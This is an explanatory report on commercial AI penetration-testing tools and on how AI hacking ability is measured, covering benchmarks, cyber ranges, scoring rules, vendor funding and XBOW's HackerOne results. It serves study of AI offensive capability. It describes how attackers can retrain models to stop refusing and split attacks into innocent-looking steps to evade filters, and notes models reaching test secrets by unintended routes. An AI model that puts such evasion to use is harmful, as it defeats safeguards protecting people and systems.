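# Commercial demand for AI security tools and the measurement of AI hacking ability

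## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the ways AI hacking skill is tested

AI hacking skill is an AI system's ability to find security flaws in software and take advantage of them. Security companies sell this skill. Their AI systems probe a customer's programs and networks for weaknesses so that the customer can repair them before criminals use them. The companies that build the underlying models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also track the skill as a danger, because a model that can break into networks with permission could also do so without it. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests. Most of the vocabulary used to describe this skill is older than these AI products.

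### One flaw in a web shop

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone break its security. For example, a customer of an online lamp shop opens an invoice at a web address ending in "invoice=1041", changes the last digit to 2, and sees a stranger's name, home address and order. The vulnerability is a missing check. The shop's program checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that invoice 1042 belongs to that visitor.

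Flaws of this type are common. CodePath's *Insecure Direct Object Reference*, a teaching page with a similar invoice example, places them in the top category of the 2025 list of web application risks from OWASP, a non-profit security foundation. Other vulnerabilities are in a system's settings rather than its code. UK Government Security's *Domain and vulnerability knowledge base* gives the example of unchanged default passwords.

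An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden. For the lamp shop, it could be ten lines of code that request every invoice from 1 to 60,000 and save the replies. Deleting that code would not fix the vulnerability, because the vulnerability is in the shop's own program.

Now suppose the shop rents its software from a maker that supplies thousands of other shops. As long as the maker does not know about the flaw, no fix exists, and the flaw is a *zero-day*. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* explains that the flaw becomes an "n-day" once it is public. It stays dangerous for every shop that has not installed the fix. Many tests of AI models use n-days because the testers need to know the right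 answer in advance.

A criminal who found the flaw would run the script quietly. A security firm might find it during a *penetration test*, an authorised attack on a customer's systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes this in *CHECK penetration testing* as an attempt to breach a system "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". A vulnerability assessment looks for potential weaknesses, while a penetration test also shows how easy they are to exploit, according to the British government guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing*. An independent researcher could report the flaw for a *bug bounty*, a payment an organisation offers to outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its systems.

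The maker must first decide whether the reported flaw is real, whoever sent the report. A scanning program might detect that the address accepts any invoice number but not that another part of the system refuses the request. Its report would then be a *false positive*, a reported vulnerability that isn't real, and someone would waste an afternoon investigating it. NCSC New Zealand tells organisations that use AI for this work to set up a process for filtering out false positives.

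If the flaw is real, the repair is simple in this case. The maker changes the program to check, on every request, that the user is allowed to see the requested object, as Montana State University's *Insecure Direct Object References* recommends. The maker then tests that the old script fails and that customers can still open their own invoices. Anthropic built automatic versions of both tests for AI systems that write patches. The maker ships the patch, and the shops install it, though some do so late.

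### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Going from discovering a flaw to exploiting it takes only a few minutes' work in the lamp shop, but much more in a web browser. A typical browser flaw is a memory error, in which odd code from a web page causes the browser to write data into a part of memory it should not touch. Often the browser just crashes. To turn the crash into an exploit, an attacker has to control which data are written where, use them to make the program run the attacker's own instructions, and then escape the sandbox, the walled-off area in which a browser runs code from web pages.

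A model can therefore be strong at finding flaws but ordinary at exploiting them, as one of the best models was for a short time. In early 2026 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search Mozilla's Firefox browser for vulnerabilities. In two weeks the model found 22, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high severity. Anthropic then gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked it to write exploits, counting one as successful only if it read and wrote a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits, which worked only because Anthropic had removed the sandbox and some other defences. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw was about ten times cheaper than exploiting one, which gave defenders the advantage.

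It did not last. In April Anthropic repeated the exploit experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and counted 181 working exploits.

The episode is a good reason to check which skill a score measures. A company that wants a list of repairs can make good use of a model that only finds flaws, while an attacker also needs an exploit. The two skills help each other, since a working exploit is the best proof that a reported flaw is real. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes Mythos Preview's low number of false positives partly to its skill at writing exploits. Epoch AI also collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measure exploitation. As of June 2026, it knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models.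 Comparing models on that skill therefore meant relying on case reports and counts of published vulnerabilities.

### Kinds of test, from puzzles to live software

The easiest tests to run are *capture-the-flag tasks*, staged hacking exercises in which the model proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Testers set up a small target, such as a website with a weak login or a badly encrypted file, and hide the string behind it. A computer can mark the answer, and difficulty can range from beginner to expert. The format came from contests between human hackers. A success proves that the model can apply a technique to a target that somebody has made breakable, but the model doesn't have to determine whether a way in exists. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that even the expert tasks test single skills in isolation.

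In tests of vulnerability reproduction, the model receives an old version of a real program and a description of a known flaw in it, and must produce an input that makes the program crash. Testers count a success only if the input crashes the old version and not the patched one. Success shows that the model can navigate a large body of unfamiliar code and reach the faulty line. It does not show that the model would have noticed the flaw without the description, or that the flaw is of any use to an attacker. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such an input, known as a proof-of-concept, establishes only that a bug is reproducible or reachable. Because the flaws are public, the model may also be recalling what it read about them in training.

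Tests of exploit development start from the same kind of known flaw, but the model must produce the harmful result. Cheng and colleagues describe two recent benchmarks that score this differently. ExploitBench divides the steps to a full exploit into 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one. For the higher capabilities, the program reruns the exploit with the contents of memory in shuffled positions, so an exploit that relies on one memorised address fails. In ExploitGym, the model must fetch a secret that only code with forbidden privileges can reach, and a second model then judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. The judge is necessary because models often reach the secret another way. Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets, 157 of them through the intended flaw. Success in these tests shows that the model can use a given flaw to cause harm, with whatever defences the testers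 left on. In the standard ExploitGym setting, those defences are off.

A real intrusion involves more than one program. The attacker breaks into one machine, looks around, steals a password, moves to the next machine and recovers from mistakes along the way. Testers imitate this with a *cyber range*, a simulated network for trying a multi-step attack from start to finish. One of AISI's ranges is a company network with a 32-step route from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. When Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Nobody was defending the range, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

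Ranges have since become harder, and models have kept up. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced eight open ranges with 156 internal machines, concluded that AI systems still could not reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route, in every completed run. The models were given only a goal and worked out new techniques as they went. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff or incident response, that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is therefore strong evidence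 about well-secured networks that nobody is monitoring, but much weaker evidence about networks with active defenders.

In searches of live software, the model gets the current version of a product that people use, and nobody knows whether it contains a flaw to find. Anthropic used the current version of Firefox because a model cannot have memorised a vulnerability that no one has reported. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, describes a suite of this type. The model receives a security objective for off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that ran commands with the privileges of the database server.

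This kind of test gives the most direct proof, because the flaw exposed people who use the product. Failures are harder to interpret, since a model may find nothing because it is weak or because the product is sound. The number of flaws found also depends on spending as well as skill, and Epoch AI warns that a jump in reported vulnerabilities after a model's launch may partly reflect a jump in spending on the search. Outsiders have to wait for the details, which Irregular withholds while the flaws may still be present in deployed systems. Searching one database or browser also doesn't test a model's ability to carry out a long campaign across a network, which ranges were built to test, so the ranking of tests by realism is only rough.

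### What lies behind a score

Two testers can give the same model the same tasks and report different scores. One cause is the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, repeated attempts and checks. Cheng and colleagues report that every model tested on ExploitBench had the same harness and at most 300 turns, but in one variant the harness also sent messages urging a model to continue if it stopped early. Published comparisons are often less uniform. For example, *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, lists scores that developers measured themselves alongside scores from its own common setup.

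*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's best performance in a test. Part of it is the budget, meaning how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) the model may use. Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's ranges when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so its score there is a lower bound on its ability.

The rule for counting successes can affect a score as much as the budget does. AISI averages over single attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI scores its capture-the-flag tasks by "pass@12", which credits the model if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 12, this is about 0.72. The same model could therefore be correctly reported as scoring 10% on the task when single attempts are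 averaged, or about 72% under pass@12.

A *saturated benchmark* is a test on which the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. This can happen below 100%, because some benchmarks contain faulty tasks that no model could solve. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the company worried that the answers had leaked into the training data and built a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws.

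Many of these results appear in a *system card*, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Developers also compare the results with a *risk threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold OpenAI calls Critical, and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections.

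### Who reads the scores

A buyer of a security product wants to know what it will find on their own systems in an ordinary run, at what price and with how many false positives, so the 10% figure is the useful one. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider a patient attacker who can try twelve times. The 72% figure is more relevant to that decision, and underestimating the model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it. Members of the public want to know whether their bank or hospital has become easier to attack, which depends on defences that most tests leave out. General readers met the Zero Energy result under headlines that didn't mention the misconfigured router, such as Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In May, AISI researchers had cautioned in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier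 projections* against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

Sellers use the scores too. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a sales page for security customers, cites a ladder of exploit tiers and says that only Mythos passed the tier at which "the model fully controls the system". The tiers look like those of ExploitBench, whose highest tier, according to Cheng and colleagues, corresponds to control of one browser tab. The security company SpecterOps, which helped AISI build the Zero Energy range, also sells such ranges and quotes AISI's thanks in *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Selling ranges could lead to harder and more realistic tests than a public institute would manage alone. But demand for good scores may also shape which tests get built and how people describe the results. A developer deciding whether to release a model would then be relying on scores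 chosen partly to help sales.

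## Who buys AI security tools and what the buyers need measured

The market for AI security tools, where good scores help sales, grew very quickly in 2026. On 3 December, two sellers announced a combined $510 million in new funding. One of them, Aikido, is now valued at $4 billion, up from $1 billion in January.

### Buyers and investors

Companies that write software want to find the flaws in their code before anyone else does. Aikido's AI agents look for those flaws, then write and deploy the fixes. According to *Cyber bonanza* (Riley, 2026), more than 200,000 teams use the product, customers include Revolut and Toyota, and Aikido claims that its revenue has grown fivefold since January. Organisations that run large networks worry more about intruders who get in and move from machine to machine. Method Security sells them AI agents that attack the customer's own network. Its customers include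 the investment firm Blackstone and US Cyber Command.

Both groups could hire people for this work, but human penetration tests are expensive and often take weeks (SiliconANGLE, *Automated vulnerability detection startup Xbow nabs $120M*, 2026). A company that changes its software every day would get a report on a version it no longer runs. XBOW, a startup that sells automated penetration tests, argues in its funding announcement (2026) that human testers cannot keep pace with AI-driven attackers or modern software development.

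Horizon3.ai's product, NodeZero, attacks a customer's live network by chaining weak passwords, misconfigurations and similar gaps into a route a real intruder could take. After the customer makes repairs, NodeZero repeats the attack to confirm that the route is closed. The company publishes unusually full usage figures. SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026) reports more than 6,500 customer organisations, up from about 3,000 in June 2025, and 120% growth in annual recurring revenue in a year. The US National Security Agency is a customer.

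Investors also funded newer companies. Armadin launched with $190 million (SecurityWeek, *Kevin Mandia’s Armadin Launches With $190 Million in Funding*). Its founder also founded Mandiant, a well-known firm that investigates computer break-ins. RunSybil uses AI agents to hack company software (Goldman 2026, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil founded by OpenAI's first security hire*). XBOW added $35 million to its March round two months later (SecurityWeek, *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $35 Million*). The Amsterdam company Hadrian raised $40 million (Townsend 2026, *Hadrian Raises $40 Million to Expand Autonomous Offensive Security Platform*). The French company Hackuity raised $19 million to help security teams sort through the vulnerabilities AI tools find, which Dina (2026) describes as overwhelming those teams (*Hackuity raises $19M to help security teams sort through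 AI-found vulnerabilities*).

| Company | Date in 2026 | Raised | Valuation, where published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | March | $120M | over $1B | XBOW |
| Armadin | March | $189.9M | – | SecurityWeek |
| RunSybil | March | $40M | – | Goldman |
| XBOW (extension) | May | $35M | – | SecurityWeek |
| Horizon3.ai | August | $250M | over $2B ($650M in June 2025) | SiliconANGLE |
| Hackuity | September | $19M | – | Dina |
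| Hadrian | October | $40M | – | Townsend |
| Method | December | $140M | $1.4B | Riley |
| Aikido | December | $370M | $4B ($1B in January) | Riley |

These rounds total about $1.2 billion. They show what investors expect, which is weaker evidence of demand than what customers buy. The revenue figures come from the sellers and are growth rates, which don't show how much revenue a company has.

Some of the investors have more than a financial interest in the technology. RunSybil's backers include the Anthology Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and the venture firm Menlo Ventures. Anthropic therefore has a financial link to a company that sells AI hacking ability, which Anthropic also tracks as a danger. Armadin's investors include Google Ventures and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies.

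### The model developers' own products

Google announced Big Sleep, an agent that searches software for unknown vulnerabilities, in November 2024. It announced CodeMender, which writes fixes, in October 2025. OpenAI released Aardvark, an agent built on its GPT-5 model, in private beta on 30 October 2025.

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that reads a project's whole code repository and writes a threat model, an account of what the software has to protect and where it is exposed. Aardvark then checks each commit, a recorded change to the code, against that threat model. When it suspects a vulnerability, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated copy of the software. It attaches a proposed patch to the finding, and a person reviews the patch before it is applied.

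On 6 March 2026 OpenAI renamed the product Codex Security and opened it to paying ChatGPT customers, with the first month free. Anthropic had unveiled a rival, Claude Code Security, a few weeks earlier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security*. Anthropic now sells everything from threat modelling to patching as one continuous loop. It also runs OSS-Scanner, which scans important open-source projects and sends the results to the people who maintain them. By early November 2026 OSS-Scanner was reporting flaws to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet.

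OpenAI has published usage figures for Codex Security but no revenue figures. In the 30 days before the March launch, the product scanned 1.2 million commits. OpenAI's *Daybreak* puts the total since launch at over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had judged over 500,000 fixed. The human reviewers' count is better evidence of value, because a person at least looked at each finding. Still, a customer choosing between Codex Security and a rival would learn little from either number about how many reports were wrong or how many flaws the product missed.

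### Why a clean report proves little

When a security tool reports no vulnerabilities, the buyer cannot tell from that result alone whether the software has none or the tool missed them.

As an example with invented figures, suppose half of all programs of some type contain a serious flaw. One tool finds such a flaw nine times in ten, another finds it three times in ten, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean report from the stronger tool, the chance that the program still contains a flaw is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. After an identical report from the weaker tool, it is 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or about 41%.

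If a security tool misses a flaw, the customer may not find out, even years later. An attacker might exploit the flaw in a week, in five years or never, and a company that has had no break-ins cannot tell whether it bought a good tool or was lucky. Sellers therefore have to prove their skill somewhere other than on the customer's software.

Sellers offer several kinds of evidence that their tools work. XBOW cites its first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties. Horizon3.ai cites more than 300,000 completed penetration tests, which shows that customers trust the product on live networks but not how much it missed. OpenAI lists flaws that its agent, Aardvark, found in well-known open-source projects and that received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Aardvark had ten by its launch, and OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*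 reports fourteen. A CVE is good proof that the tool found a real flaw, but a CVE count leaves out the tool's false reports and rises with the seller's spending as well as its skill.

Tests with planted flaws come closer to measuring what a customer needs. OpenAI tested Aardvark on prepared repositories with known and artificially introduced vulnerabilities, and the agent identified 92% of them. Because OpenAI knew about these vulnerabilities in advance, it could count the ones Aardvark missed. But the artificial flaws may be easier to spot than those that experienced programmers overlooked for years, and the known ones may have been described in the model's training data.

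### Precision, recall and the cost of a real finding

The 92% figure measures *recall*, the share of the real flaws in a piece of software that a tool finds. *Precision* is the share of the tool's reports that describe real flaws. A tool that reports almost everything suspicious can have high recall but low precision, while a tool that reports only what it has proved can have high precision but low recall.

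Recall is hard to measure on a customer's software because nobody knows how many flaws there are. Precision is easier, since someone can check each report, but the checking costs money. A buyer can put both costs into one number:

cost per real finding = (price + reports × checking cost) ÷ real findings

Suppose two tools each cost $4,000 to run on the same program, and checking each report costs $150 in engineer time. Tool A produces 100 reports, of which 20 are real. The buyer pays $4,000 for the tool and $15,000 for checking, or $950 per real finding. Tool B produces 20 reports, of which 18 are real. The buyer pays $7,000 in total, or about $389 per real finding.

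Most buyers would prefer B, although A found more. If the program contains 25 real flaws, A's recall is 80% and B's is 72%. Choosing A brings two more real findings for an extra $12,000, which is a bad bargain if they are minor but a very good one if either would let a stranger take over the payment system. If automated checking cost less than about $5.70 per report, A would have the lower cost per real finding. This is one reason sellers put so much work into automatic validation, such as Aardvark's attempts to trigger each suspected flaw.

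OpenAI's published figures on precision are hard to use in this formula because they give relative improvements without the starting rates. OpenAI says that false positive rates fell by more than 50% during the beta test, and that in one case repeated scans of the same repositories produced 84% less noise. A fall by half could mean from 80% of reports to 40%, or from 10% to 5%, which would leave engineers with very different workloads. OpenAI also points out that critical findings appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the commits it scanned (792 findings in 1.2 million commits), as a sign that the product keeps noise low. But that rate does not show what share of the findings were correct.

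The figures from curl are much more useful because the people who received the reports checked them and published the results. On 5 November 2026, OSS-Scanner emailed the project to report 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no security importance, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

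Of the 45 reports, 5 described a vulnerability, a precision of 11%. If any real defect counts, 41 were correct, a precision of 91%. Both figures are accurate, so a seller could advertise 91% while a maintainer complains about 11%. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but thought they used the word "vulnerability" far too readily. Part of the gap between the two figures arose because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

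Even when a scan is free, the recipient has to pay for checking its findings. At the $150 per check used above, 45 checks would cost $6,750, or $1,350 for each confirmed vulnerability and about $165 for each real defect. The actual work at curl stretched over days. Stenberg submitted the reports gradually to avoid overwhelming the team, and he found them too long to read comfortably. Some of the proposed patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote, and he was considering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained this trivial.

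OpenAI heard similar complaints before it launched Codex Security. Open-source maintainers told the company that they were getting too many low-quality reports. The main constraint is now checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them, and some of the new money has moved to that work. Hackuity sells help with sorting the reports. Aikido's chief executive, Willem Delbare, said in December that AI had "commoditized" the detection of vulnerabilities and that the bottleneck was now getting fixes into use. Aikido sells fixes, so he has a reason to say this, but curl's experience supports his claim.

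A risk assessor would instead compare A and B by the most dangerous flaw each found. 80 false reports hardly matter if one of the other 20 describes a flaw that would let an attacker into a hospital's network. False reports are also less of a problem for attackers than for buyers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal who tries attacks on thousands of targets and loses little when most of them fail. That criminal might well pick Tool A. A developer that improved a model's precision to please customers could leave the model just as dangerous, and one that reported only average precision could hide an increase in the worst-case danger.

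### Training models for defensive work

For some years, AI developers could describe hacking skill as a side effect of making models better at programming. Anthropic says this of its earlier models, but says it no longer relied on general progress when it built Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. A small research team worked to make the model better at finding vulnerabilities in code, patching them and testing for weaknesses in simulated systems. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the larger Claude Opus 4.1 on many aspects of security work, and was cheaper and faster.

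In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic said it had concentrated in this effort on finding flaws, patching and basic penetration testing "as opposed to dominantly offensive capabilities". The distinction is not sharp, because a model that learns penetration testing also learns how to attack.

OpenAI made a similar commitment in December 2025. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announces investment in models for defensive tasks such as auditing code and patching vulnerabilities, and acknowledges that defence and attack often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. It also reports that scores on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

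In February 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. It was also the first model that OpenAI classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, one of the risk thresholds in its safety policy. OpenAI described the classification as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The training probably contributed to the higher rating, which depends partly on finding vulnerabilities, but this is not proven, because each new model was also better at programming in general.

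It is uncertain how much of this training is due to commercial demand. Both companies attribute it to defenders' needs and the urgency of the threat, and neither mentions revenue. The sequence of products suggests that sales mattered too. OpenAI had customers using Aardvark in October, promised better defensive models in December, had trained one directly for the task by February, and widened access to the product in March.

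The link is clear for the startups. Armadin says it trains its own models to match a first-rate team of human attackers. Experienced hackers teach XBOW's system how to hack. Horizon3.ai considers the attack data from its customers' networks the asset that a rival would find hardest to copy, and each sale gives it more of that data for improving its product.

### The case for teaching agents to hack

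Zhuo and colleagues give the fullest argument that defenders should want this training. They start from the price of skilled labour. A sophisticated attack used to take an expert weeks or months, so criminals either concentrated on a few rich targets or sent the same crude attack to everyone. Most organisations were safe from tailored attacks because targeting them individually wasn't worth the effort.

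AI agents change that calculation. An attack is worth attempting when p × G > c, where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of the attempt. If the gain is $10,000 and an attempt takes $5,000 of an expert's time, the attacker needs at least an even chance of success to break even. If an agent can make the attempt for $5, one success in 2,000 is enough. These figures are invented, but they show how cheap attempts make small companies and neglected systems worth attacking, and why Zhuo and colleagues think that even mediocre agents would be dangerous.

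Zhuo and colleagues also argue that capable attackers will get around the safeguards developers rely on. Removing hacking material from training data does not remove a model's general ability to reason about code. An attacker can retrain a model to stop it refusing requests. Filters on a model's answers look for harmful content, but an attack can consist of many steps that each look innocent. Restrictions on access work only until someone releases or steals a comparable model. Zhuo and colleagues therefore conclude that defenders need attacking agents of their own to learn what attacks to expect.

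They propose three measures. First, researchers should build benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack, including stages that existing tests omit, such as linking several exploits. Second, developers should train agents for hacking directly instead of guiding a general model through a fixed procedure. Cyber ranges suit this training well because an exploit either works or fails, so the training program can reward success automatically. Third, the strongest attacking agents should stay inside closely audited ranges. The public would get separate agents that draw on what the attacking agents discover but only detect and repair flaws.

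Companies have adopted direct training much faster than the confinement that was supposed to go with it. NodeZero runs on customers' live networks, and XBOW advertises that its agents work safely in live systems. Customers have good reason to want this, since a copy of a network may lack the forgotten password that would let an intruder in. But the argument by Zhuo and colleagues only partly supports these products. They argued for building such agents under containment, which does not by itself justify selling them widely.

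The obvious objection is that attackers gain the same skill. Aikido acknowledged in its own funding announcement that the new capability "cuts both ways". Zhuo and colleagues concede that keeping expert-level agents in the hands of responsible researchers would be harder than training them. They tentatively suggest limiting the deeper attack abilities to authorised users, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that access restrictions fail once capable models spread. The two positions are compatible only if restrictions are expected to delay attackers while defenders use the better agents first. The benefit then depends on how long that lead lasts and how much defenders repair before it ends.

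The plan to release only defensive agents has a similar problem. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user could be a programmer preparing a patch or an attacker studying someone else's program. An agent that only detects flaws would still help the attacker, who has to find a flaw before exploiting it. This mattered less when exploiting vulnerabilities was much harder than finding them, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but that gap closed within months.

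Good detection can help even attackers who have no AI, because a newly published patch shows them where the flaw was. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that a boom in discovery could put many systems at risk if repairs cannot keep up. A software company that installs fixes within hours almost always benefits from faster discovery. But a hospital may have to take equipment out of service to install a patch, so it is poorly placed to fix each newly published flaw before attackers exploit it.

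## How sellers of AI penetration testing test their own agents

XBOW first tried to prove its agents' skill in 2024 with staged web hacking tasks, then tested them on live targets on HackerOne. In August 2025, it used its results to argue that GPT-5 was much better at hacking than OpenAI's own tests had indicated.

### The 104 tasks and the five human testers

XBOW paid penetration testing firms to write 104 capture-the-flag tasks, each a small web application with a flaw that leads to a hidden string. It gave the firms a list of vulnerability types to cover and let them design the tasks, as Waisman explains in *XBOW validation benchmarks* (2024). The tasks were new, so no model could have read the solutions during training.

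In August 2024 XBOW published a comparison of its system with five professional testers, who had 40 hours to solve as many tasks as they could. XBOW reports that its system solved 85% of the tasks in 28 minutes. The most senior tester, Federico Muttis, who had more than 20 years of experience, also solved 85%, while another experienced tester solved 59%. All five testers together solved 87.5%, about three tasks more than the system.

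The equal scores are more informative than the difference in time. The testers had up to forty hours to solve the tasks, and XBOW does not say when Muttis last solved one. Attempting the tasks one at a time in 28 minutes would allow 16 seconds for each, so the system almost certainly attacked many at once. Its elapsed time then depends on how many computers XBOW rents, and the company published no cost for the run.

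Muttis also beat the system on the hardest tasks, but there are only eight of them. Most of the score came from easy and medium tasks, which XBOW considers closer to the flaws found in practice. In every task, though, the tester knows that there is an exploitable flaw.

Later descriptions leave out that limit. Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, writes that XBOW matched a senior tester's "40-hour assessment" in 28 minutes. Muttis was solving puzzles, whereas a tester assessing a customer's network has to find out what is there, decide what matters and explain it to the owner.

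### Rivals' scores on the same tasks

XBOW published the tasks later in 2024, with a distinctive piece of text in them so that AI developers could recognise the files and keep them out of training data. This let anyone check a seller's score by running the same tasks, but XBOW could no longer guarantee that models hadn't seen the solutions.

Rivals soon used the tasks in their own advertising. Penetrify's *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN* claims a score of 104 out of 104, calls the tasks "104 real pentests", and lists a price of $37.50 a scan. pwnkit scored 70%, and its makers list a competitor called KinoSec at 92.3%. Shannon solved 100 of the 104 on a version with the hints removed, but it had access to the applications' source code. Its makers point out that XBOW and the best human scored 85% without source code, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

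A developer can raise a score on a public test without making the product better for customers. For example, if an agent fails a task that involves an encrypted cookie, the developer can read the solution, add an instruction about that kind of cookie and run the task again. The score rises by one, but the instruction may never help on a customer's website. This can happen without anyone cheating. A company that tries ten versions of its agent and keeps the one with the best score is also fitting the agent to the test.

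RedPick's *XBOW CTF Lab* reports a perfect score, but the agent solved the last 16 tasks, including seven of the eight hard ones, on a single day in March 2026. A better model or changes aimed at those 16 tasks could explain this. pwnkit's agent failed one task with a limit of 15 turns and solved it when its developer raised the limit to 25. Raising the limit was reasonable, but on a customer's website the developer would not have known that there was still a vulnerability to find.

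Another seller, ZeroPath, tried to fix the test. Its *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* (2024) describes a version that removes the hints that favoured AI tools and adds tests for false positives. The original scoring counts only captured strings, so it does not penalise an agent for raising false alarms.

### First place on HackerOne

XBOW next entered its system in the bug bounty programmes that companies run through HackerOne, where it tested live systems and the companies decided whether each report had any value. In June 2025 XBOW announced that it had reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard, and it finished the second quarter in first place worldwide, according to Waisman (2025) in *XBOW on HackerOne*. Prins, writing for HackerOne in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, confirms the US rank and notes that it measures reputation.

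According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, an accepted report earns a hacker 7 of these points, and a bounty adds between 10 and 50 more, depending on how large it is by that company's standards. A report closed as "informative" doesn't change the total, and one rejected as not applicable reduces it by 5. A hacker who reports many modest flaws can therefore outrank one who spends months on a single serious flaw. Four accepted reports with small bounties earn 68 points, while one with a very large bounty earns 57.

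XBOW did send many. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* counts nearly 1,060 submissions and claims that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". Its own breakdown contradicts this:

| Status of report | Number |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (accepted but mostly not fixed) | 303 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

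Of the 886 reports that had been judged, companies accepted 433, or 49%. If every duplicate also described a real flaw, the share of valid reports would be 72%. XBOW attributes many of the "informative" results to programme rules that exclude some types of flaw, so some of those reports were probably correct as well.

Prins and XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, also disagree about how severe the flaws are. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Prins says that tools like XBOW's excel in volume but not yet in business impact. XBOW's figures for 90 days list 54 critical and 242 high-severity reports out of 885, or about a third. But companies had accepted only 433 reports in total, so more than half of the 885 ratings belong to reports that had not been accepted.

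People contributed more to the climb than XBOW's phrase "no human input" implies. Staff helped work out which systems each programme allowed hackers to attack, and the company built a scoring system to choose promising targets. Its security team read every report before submission because HackerOne's rules required it. One programme still removed XBOW under its ban on automatic scanners. HackerOne later separated companies from individuals on the leaderboard after complaints that a venture-funded firm was competing against individuals.

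The rank is good evidence that XBOW's agents could find real flaws in many kinds of live systems, which the 104 tasks could not establish. It does not measure the flaws they missed, and it is little evidence of value for money. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had earned less from bounties than it spent running the system. In August 2025 XBOW stopped pursuing the leaderboard and turned to selling pre-release software testing.

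### Programs that check each exploit

Language models often report flaws that do not exist, and these false reports make up a larger share of the total when real flaws are rare. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, compared the search for vulnerabilities to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among 10,000 people, the test will find about one real case and raise about 100 false alarms, so a positive result has about a 1% chance of being right.

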